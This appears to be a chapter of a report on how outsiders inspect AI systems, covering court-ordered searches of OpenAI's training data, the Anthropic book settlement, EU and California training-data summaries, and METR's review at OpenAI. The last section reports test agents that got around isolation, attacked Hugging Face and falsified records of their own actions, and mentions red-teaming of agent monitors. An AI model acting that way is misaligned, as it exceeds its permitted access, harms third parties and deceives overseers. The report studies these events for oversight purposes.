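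The gap limits what outsiders can learn about the systems most people use. Some dangerous abilities may appear only in models more capable than Olmo, and each company trains with its own data and methods. Engels and Nanda could use Olmo's public prompts to investigate Gemini because they work at Google DeepMind and had access to Gemini. An outside researcher could run the Olmo part of that study but would need Google's cooperation for the Gemini part.

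## The New York Times v. OpenAI: training data inspected under court order

OpenAI keeps the training data behind ChatGPT secret, but lawyers and technical experts working for The New York Times have searched it. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Other publishers, including the Daily News, brought similar cases, and the same federal court in New York now handles them together. As parties to a lawsuit, the publishers could demand evidence that an ordinary journalist or researcher could not.

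### How a lawsuit opens secret data

Before an American civil trial, each side must give the other relevant evidence in a stage called discovery. A party can ask for documents, send written questions, question witnesses under oath, or inspect material that is too bulky to hand over. If the other side refuses, a judge decides whether it must comply and can penalise a party that disobeys.

A protective order keeps trade secrets from competitors and the public. The Southern District of New York's *Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which covers parallel cases by book authors against OpenAI, lets a party label material as confidential. A party can use a stricter label, "attorneys' eyes only", for material whose disclosure could cause serious harm. Lawyers and approved experts can read this material, but the lawyers' clients generally cannot. OpenAI's training data carries the stricter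 label, so the Times's reporters cannot look at it.

In February 2024 the Times asked for a list of every item in the training data. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect the data themselves. The publishers thought OpenAI should do the searching, since it had made the copies and knew how it stored them. At a hearing that September, OpenAI said it had no tools for searching the data efficiently and that the job would take either side a very long time. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the evidence disputes, told the two sides to set up an inspection.

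### The inspection room

Wang approved the rules in October 2024, in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024). The inspectors worked in a secure room at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, or at another place of its choosing, on a laptop that could reach the training data but no unauthorised computer. The main conditions were:

- The publishers had to name each inspector to OpenAI five business days before that person's first visit. Inspectors signed a confidentiality agreement, showed official photo identification and signed a log every day.
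- Nobody could bring in a phone, camera or storage device. OpenAI could watch from outside the room to make sure nobody copied the data.
- Inspectors could take notes on a separate computer and record, for example, how many matches a search had found. They could not copy any training data into the notes.
- If they needed an extract for court papers, they saved it in a special folder. OpenAI then had seven business days to hand over a copy or object.
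- They could ask for extra search software, normally a week ahead, and OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse it.

The publishers supplied the text of their articles and searched for it in several hundred terabytes of data. A program that reads one gigabyte a second would take about three and a half days to go through 300 terabytes once, so an interruption could set the search back by days. Searching a prepared index like Olmo's avoids reading through all the data.

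In a joint letter with OpenAI on 1 November 2024, the publishers (the "News Plaintiffs" in court) reported that their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room. They said they had found millions of their works but did not know how many more there were. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and shut down searches still running.

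OpenAI blamed the publishers' consultants for overloading the system with badly formed searches, and said the disruptions stopped once they managed the computer's resources better. OpenAI had installed hundreds of tools for the consultants, but said they had also asked for some that were irrelevant, such as software for handling maps and sound, and some that did not exist.

The publishers wanted OpenAI to admit which of their works it had used for each of eight families of models. OpenAI objected that the requests covered nearly 20 million works and amounted to almost 500 million questions. Nobody could answer that many by hand, so whether OpenAI could feasibly respond depended largely on whether it had a program that could match articles against its training data, which would let it answer many questions at once.

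### The lost search results

On 14 November 2024 the publishers lost much of their work. They had spent more than 150 hours since the start of the month searching on two virtual machines (computers simulated on larger ones) provided by OpenAI, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). They told Wang that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results on one of the machines. MediaPost reported that the publishers had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folders and file names.

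In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says instead that the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times should not have been using to store results. OpenAI says that no actual data was lost and that the Times only needed to run its searches again.

Both sides agree that the folders disappeared but disagree about who was to blame. The searches had taken so long that repeating them was a bigger job than OpenAI suggests. The accident exposed a weakness in the arrangement, because the inspectors' detailed results stayed on a machine that OpenAI managed. A separate backup, under the same confidentiality rules, would have protected them. The publishers say they then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

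### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users. The training data doesn't show this, so they asked for records of users' conversations. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order overrode the choices of users who had nothing to do with the case. It says it has since restored their control over deleted chats.

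The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with personal details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Conversations without any news articles are also needed to work out how common copying is.

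In its objection, OpenAI (2025) described the conversations as private and cited a law article on how often anonymisation fails. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext. The concern was real, because people tell ChatGPT things that could identify them even without a name. But removing too much makes the records useless. OpenAI's first version, in December 2025, had 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". The publishers say even the later version hid some of their own names and web addresses, which they needed for their searches.

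PPC Land reported that OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. At that rate, a billion conversations a week would produce about 1,200 reproductions.

The publishers dispute the sample. They say OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the selected conversations, mostly because it had kept deleting records. At the average rate, 1.7 million conversations would contain only about two of the 24 reproductions, so the replacements matter only if the missing conversations were unusual. The publishers argue they were, because the final sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question. A count of exact copies also leaves out close paraphrases.

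In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before OpenAI had a filter to block the repetition of protected text. These could show more copying than the 20 million did, because a filter can hide what a model would otherwise repeat. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal.

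### Whether OpenAI could have searched all along

In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of hiding for two years that it could search both its training data and its conversation records. They relied on sworn testimony that Vincent Monaco gave on OpenAI's behalf in April 2026. By their account, an internal project called Giraffe had built tools to search the training data for their articles. By June 2023, six months before the Times sued, OpenAI had also assembled 78 million conversations with personal details removed.

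If this is right, much of the work in San Francisco was unnecessary. OpenAI had told the publishers in 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not do what they were asking for. In August 2026 it accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

Wang had already ordered Monaco to testify a second time, after finding that he was poorly prepared and that objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the first session. Those findings give the publishers' complaint some support, but they do not prove that OpenAI lied about its tools. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the public file, because the testimony that the motion compares with OpenAI's earlier statements is redacted.

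### Anthropic's pirated books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train its Claude models. Discovery produced a detailed account of where the books came from, and Judge William Alsup published much of it in his June 2025 ruling. One of Anthropic's founders had downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site, in 2021. The company downloaded at least two million more from another pirate collection in 2022. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

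The authors' lawyers could not have established all this from the training data alone. A book's text is much the same whether a company bought or pirated it, so they also needed internal records and testimony.

Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an American exception that allows some copying without permission. The factors he weighed included how different the new use was from the original and whether it harmed the market for the books. But he held that fair use did not cover downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library.

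American law normally allows damages of between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work. For the 482,000 books eventually covered by the settlement, that meant between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book (AP, 2026), and to destroy the pirated files. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

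### What the court file leaves out

Searches like the publishers' can show that a particular article is in the training data, and often which dataset contains it. Internal documents and testimony can show how it got there. This evidence is strong because witnesses face penalties for lying and each side can challenge the other's experts.

Most of the evidence, however, is not public. The Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the authors' own case against OpenAI, alleges in one heading that OpenAI downloaded more than a certain number of books from Library Genesis, but the number is redacted. Another heading, which is not redacted, alleges that OpenAI downloaded millions of books in total without paying for them.

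Judges can limit this secrecy. OpenAI had withheld or redacted 20 documents as confidential legal advice, and Wang read them privately. She found most of those claims to be without merit, according to a letter from the Class Plaintiffs (2025). But such a ruling usually lets the opposing lawyers see the documents, while the public may still have to wait for a trial. A settlement can prevent a trial, as happened with Anthropic.

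The law also determines who can inspect training data and what they look for. The Anthropic settlement covers far fewer books than the company downloaded, mainly because it excludes duplicates and books not registered with the US Copyright Office in time. A person whose passport or medical photograph was in the training data would have no copyright claim over the passport, and might never learn that either was there. A publisher's expert who found such a document would have no reason to count it and could not publish it.

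Nor do the searches show how a model behaves or, as with Olmo, whether a matching article caused a particular answer.

Inspection under court order is also expensive. By July 2026 the publishers had filed at least fourteen motions and attended eleven hearings in their disputes over this evidence, and OpenAI said it had spent millions of dollars on disclosure. A freelance writer could join a class action like the authors' but could hardly run such an inspection alone. The experts also work for one side. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' lawyers cited a key study without disclosing that they had funded it, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study in October after a court order.

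### Whether lawsuits make developers more secretive

Litigation gives developers reasons to say less about their data. Rights holders can use a published list of sources to support a complaint, and without one they have to guess whether their work was used. Litigation may also discourage internal checks. OpenAI's work on detecting copied text could have helped it prevent copying, but the publishers now use that work as evidence against it, so another company's lawyers might advise against doing any. Some companies might also keep fewer records. Authors suing OpenAI accuse it of destroying data related to books.

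The public would know much less about training data without these cases. For example, a court ruling gave details of how Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, which the company had not announced. Courts can also punish the destruction of evidence. If a company deletes electronic records to keep them from an opponent, a judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

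Lawsuits also cannot be the only cause of the secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before the Times sued, it cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing in the technical report how it had built the dataset. The reply is therefore convincing about companies' past conduct but weaker for new models, because a developer that has watched these cases has a strong reason to publish less unless a law requires it to publish more.

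### Where the cases stand

*Bartz* is essentially over, except for payments to the authors and publishers. In the New York litigation, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organisations all asked Stein in September 2026 for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are undisputed. The US government has backed the fair use defence. Stein had not ruled by early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

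His decision will also affect future inspections. If he rules that training on copyrighted articles is fair use, publishers will have less reason to search training data for them, and judges will have less reason to order companies to allow it. Plaintiffs could still ask what a company's chatbot reproduces and how the company obtained its copies, the issue that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief arguing that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

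## The European Union and California: laws that require summaries of training data

The publishers suing OpenAI could search its training data only under court order. Two laws now require developers to publish summaries that describe their training data without releasing any of it. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce it a year later. California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026.

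### What developers must disclose

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models offered in the EU, such as those behind ChatGPT, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive rather than technical, and should help copyright owners and others enforce their rights. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

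Developers fill in a six-page form that the Commission's AI Office released in July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe its three parts (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI):

- **General information:** who made the model, what kinds of data it learned from (text, images, audio or video) and roughly how much of each.
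- **Data sources:** public datasets, private or licensed data, web pages the developer collected, data from users, and synthetic data, which other AI models produced.
- **Data processing:** how the developer respected copyright owners who had opted out, and how it removed illegal content.

A developer that used synthetic data must also identify the models that produced it, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. This requirement is useful because models can pick up traits from the models that wrote their training text.

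The amounts are very approximate. Maynard explains in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers choose one of three bands for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. Olmo 3, with 5.9 trillion tokens, would fall in the same band as a model trained on a thousandth as much text.

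California's law covers generative AI systems, meaning those that produce text, images or other content, if the public in California can use them. It reaches back to systems released since 2022, and PPC Land lists three exemptions, for systems used only for cybersecurity, for flying aircraft or for national defence. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve points:

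1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. how many data points they contain, as a range or an estimate
4. what types of data they contain
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
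9. whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and for what purpose
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

California has no standard form, so each developer decides how to present these points and how much to write about each.

### What OpenAI's summaries tell a reader

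OpenAI's California disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, complains that copyright owners cannot tell from this list whether OpenAI used their work, and that nobody can tell whether the data includes private information. Anthropic's first disclosure was similarly broad, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

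The law is partly to blame. Point 5 concerns whether the datasets contain any copyrighted material, and for a model trained on a large part of the web the answer is almost certainly yes, so a particular writer can't learn from it whether their own work was used. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, was trained on one of her drawings. The summary may give her the name of a dataset and when it was collected, which she can look into, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

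The summary OpenAI published in Europe for its model GPT-5.5 is easier to compare with others, because it follows the Commission's form. According to Maynard, OpenAI reports in it that the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, as well as images, audio and video. OpenAI also states that it used user data, which it describes as data from products such as ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and not logs of interactions with its models. The developers of Apertus, the open Swiss model, state that they used no user data. This difference could matter to someone deciding which model to trust with a private document.

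The form shows whether a developer used data from its users but not how much, so a company that took nearly all its training data from customers would tick the same box as one that took a single file. The figure for text is no more helpful, because SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion weights, falls in the same band as GPT-5.5.

Maynard also points out that the form does not define "publicly available". Library Genesis, the pirate site in the Anthropic case, was open to anyone, so a developer could conceivably put such a source under the same heading as Wikipedia. Nobody outside the company checks the answers before the company publishes them.

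### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the form down into 242 questions so that they could judge consistently how well developers had filled it in. For example, one question is whether a developer gave its name, and another is whether it gave its contact details. An assessor scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. More important questions carry more weight.

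Suppose one important question has a weight of 3 and two minor ones have a weight of 1 each (these weights are invented). A developer that answers the minor questions fully and the important one partly would get

(3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 3.5 / 5 = 70%.

Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, which is meant to reflect whether people could act on the information. The assessors leave out questions that do not apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data loses no points for leaving those questions blank. They average the results across eight sections and convert the totals into letter grades.

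By January 2026 the researchers had found only five documents to assess:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

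The Apertus team completed every field, marked the ones that did not apply, and lost a few points for irrelevant details. SpeakLeash, a Polish open project, lost points for referring readers to other documents for information that belonged in the summary. Microsoft omitted whole sections. In the field for whether the developer used public datasets, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

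Phi-4's failing grade needs qualification because Microsoft never said that the document, which it called a "data summary," was meant to satisfy Article 53. The researchers included it because it closely resembled the form. Phi-4 also came out in December 2024, so Microsoft did not have to publish a summary until August 2027.

The high grades show that a developer completed the form well, not that its answers are true. Bria AI, which makes image generators, said it had trained only on licensed data. That left it little to disclose, and it scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections. An assessor can check such answers against the data only if the data is open, as it is for Apertus. One researcher graded each document and a second reviewed the result with the first, so the study does not show whether two people grading separately would have agreed.

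The researchers had first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from December 2025, had already criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing new models without summaries. The duty to publish them was in force by then, but the Commission could not yet penalise companies that ignored it.

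These companies were not much more open elsewhere. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about their models. Orr reports that its December 2025 edition found the make-up of training data to be among the most opaque subjects, particularly how companies acquire the data and its properties. California's law took effect shortly afterwards, so later editions may show whether the law has made a difference.

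### What the leading developers have published since

All six companies have now published summaries for at least some of their models. In AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, the research group in Dublin to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong reported a sudden increase in filings. The group's running tally, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80. Most of the leading developers' grades are mediocre:

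| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

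The most useful details are often missing. Most developers state that they used Common Crawl, the web archive behind LAION-5B, but not which version. Common Crawl publishes a new version every few weeks or months. If a newspaper knew which versions a developer had used, it could check whether they contained its articles. Finding them would not prove that the developer had kept them after filtering, but it would give the newspaper something to ask about.

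Developers must also name the websites whose data they collected themselves, but the lab found no developer that had done so. Some, such as Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Website owners need those names to block the crawlers. Other answers are noncommittal. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content, so a reader cannot tell whether it did.

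Even finding a summary can be hard. There is no central register, and OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. Google covers whole families of models in one document although it trained them differently.

The lab also lists 46 models, 14 of them made by Google, that seem to need a summary but for which it could find none. This list is preliminary, and some of the gaps may be lawful. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a modified version of Luna, one summary may be enough, but outsiders do not know how the two are related.

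These grades reflect the researchers' opinion of what the law requires, and only the Commission can decide that a summary breaks it. Still, a French start-up and a Swiss public project have done much better than companies with far more staff, so the form cannot be too difficult to complete. Large companies have more to lose by completing it, though, because they face more lawsuits and have more valuable secrets to protect.

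### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act also lets the Commission see more than the public does. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the Commission's main powers are to demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations of a model (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). For an evaluation, it can ask for access through an interface or by other technical means, including the source code. European inspectors could therefore get much more than black-box access if they could not answer their questions from a company's documents.

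Companies have strong reasons to cooperate with the Commission, which can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict access to the European market and fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

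Most of what outsiders know about the contents of the Commission's requests comes from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked about 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose developers that had published no training data summary or had not answered earlier, informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and it can fine the company for ignoring that too.

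The Commission also sent some developers of the most advanced models questions about safety. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. Regulators could learn a good deal from the answers about inspections that companies have so far arranged on their own terms. Virkkunen did not name the recipients at first. In October she said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

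The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in the summer in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, the AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

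By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. An investigation might fail because the Act exempts research. The incidents happened during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from one. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

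There is no public evidence yet that the Commission has used its power to evaluate a model. Until it does, it depends largely on what companies choose to write in their replies. Several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made this point in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They want the EU to develop ways to check companies' claims, for example about their test results. The AI Office has taken some steps that could help, including introducing a tool for whistleblowers and appointing a lead scientific adviser on testing.

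### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI sued to block California's law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. The company made three constitutional arguments:

- Its choice of training data is a trade secret, and forcing it to reveal the secret takes its property without compensation.
- The law compels it to speak, which the First Amendment generally forbids.
- The law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose.

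xAI asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026, in what AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* calls the first federal ruling to uphold a state law on AI transparency. It is a ruling on whether xAI was likely to win, so the main case is still undecided.

Bernal accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret. But xAI had not shown that its datasets, or its ways of processing them, were unusually sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. This was hard to prove because xAI would have had to describe the secret in some detail. xAI has since weakened its argument by publishing European summaries for Grok, since whatever it disclosed there is no longer secret in California. But California's twelve points do not exactly match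 the European form, so xAI may still have secrets to protect.

The argument about speech depends on what kind of speech a summary is. American courts let governments require sellers to state plain facts about their products, as food companies do on their labels, but are much stricter when a law forces someone to take a position on a controversial subject. xAI suggests that California wanted the disclosures partly because of concerns about bias in AI, which is a political subject. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that developers must disclose only the sources and technical characteristics of their data and don't have to report on bias. It also considers xAI's complaint about the law's exemptions for security and defence weak.

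xAI appealed, and called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief, as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that facts which help consumers choose between products are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later.

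California's defence is strongest if the summaries help consumers choose. So far they hardly do, because the law asks only for a high-level summary and most developers describe the same few kinds of source in similar words. More detailed summaries would help consumers more, but they would also strengthen xAI's claim that the law exposes trade secrets. The state can avoid much of this difficulty by pointing out that the law does not require such detail.

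### Whether a list of contents is enough

Orr's main objection would apply even if every developer completed the forms perfectly. He argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there, and that people need the reasons to challenge the choice. For example, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all run their own crawlers, but outsiders do not know how these crawlers prioritise pages. Earlier research on crawlers suggests that they can favour older, well-connected websites in English. A list of websites would show the result, but not whether anyone at the company had intended it or considered an alternative. Journalists had the same problem in Rotterdam, where they had the welfare model's training data but the city would not say how it had chosen the people in it.

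He also thinks summaries make the work look tidier than it was, because developers build datasets by trial and error and then describe them as if each step had followed from the last. Readers therefore never learn that the developers could have decided otherwise. Martino Lena similarly complains that companies report test results in their safety documents but do not have to disclose how they decided what counts as safe, or when to stop testing.

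Defenders of the laws accept that the summaries are limited. In March, before the leading companies had filed any in Europe, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) admitted in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the Commission's form had significant shortcomings, but still called it "our best chance" for now to see what goes into the leading models. Copyright owners could use a good summary to check whether a company had respected their wishes, and privacy regulators could use it to check whether the company was likely to have used sensitive data. Maynard, who is quite critical of the form, thinks it is still an improvement, since there was nothing before it.

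Some of this disagreement is about who the summary is for. A photographer who wants to be paid mainly needs to know whether a company used her pictures. Someone studying why a chatbot handles English better than Polish would learn more from the company's reasons for choosing its sources. Orr is right that no list can supply these reasons, but he underrates how much a precise list could help the photographer. The summaries published so far are usually too vague to help either of them.

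The laws also come slightly closer to Orr's position than he acknowledges. California requires developers to explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned or altered the data. A developer can comply with a single sentence, but a stricter regulator could insist on a substantive explanation. In Europe, most developers must also keep confidential documentation on how they obtained and selected their data, and the AI Office can demand to see it. Regulators may therefore learn the reasons behind a dataset, although the public would have no right to read them.

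## METR at OpenAI and Anthropic: expert review inside AI companies

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Unlike the European Commission, it cannot order a company to hand over documents, and it has access to AI companies only when they invite it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both invited it, and its staff read confidential records and questioned employees at each company.

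METR published the results in two reports. The first, in August, concerned OpenAI's AI agents, which had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The second, in November, estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Both were expert reviews more than audits, because METR had no fixed standard to test either company against and had to judge for itself what the evidence meant.

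METR had already done smaller jobs of this kind. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the working text a model writes for itself as it solves a problem. Companies often hide this text from users. METR also says in its list of publications that one employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI in the autumn, with a similar result.

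### What the investigators saw at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit flaws in software. An agent is a model that works through a task on a computer by itself, running commands and reading the results. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

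Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions that OpenAI agreed they could answer:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for the public or only for testing?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
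3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What reasons did they give themselves, and how did these change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to the bad behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed for such investigations in a post published the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

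OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, including more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent during the period under review. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and raw chain of thought of one agent, and its staff answered questions about the records. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

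The investigators do not list training data among their main sources. OpenAI and METR had also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose during training, so the investigators had no reason to search the data for a cause, which researchers have done with Olmo. They could report what the agents did and what reasons the agents gave, but not which part of training had made the agents willing to do it.

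OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back for two more of the same length because their drafts had pointed out gaps in the data. On the second visit, in early August, they asked how OpenAI had put the datasets together. On the third, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts, and they checked that it contained the vast majority of the relevant activity.

The extra visits changed the report considerably. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a larger project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. A team that had left after receiving the first batch of files would have published the mistake. This is a good argument for letting inspectors talk to the people who know the records and make repeat visits.

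### Using AI to read the transcripts

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. Even at an hour each, reading 1,300 of them would have taken the team nearly eleven weeks of eight-hour days. So the investigators used OpenAI's models for most of the reading and checked samples themselves.

They mainly used a model called GPT-5.6 Sol as a classifier, running it over every transcript to answer a question such as whether the agent had altered its transcript. The answers depended on how they worded the question. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The figure was around 50% in earlier sweeps, which used looser criteria.

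The classifier found 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which an agent had made the record of its actions partly false. It missed several others, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so 7% is a lower limit. If the classifier had caught four out of five cases, for example, the true number would be 120, or about 9%.

Some of the findings rest on small samples. To see how far one agent's influence had spread, the investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had taken on work that could be traced back to that agent. That is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%.

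The investigators' main evidence came from the agents themselves, and some of the agents had been working on ways to falsify it. The inspectors in Rotterdam and New York did not have this problem, since a welfare model, for example, does not edit the files that journalists use to check it. All the falsified entries that the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, and the steps an agent took to set them up stayed visible in its transcript. But the investigators could not rule out more skilful tampering, which would have been harder to detect.

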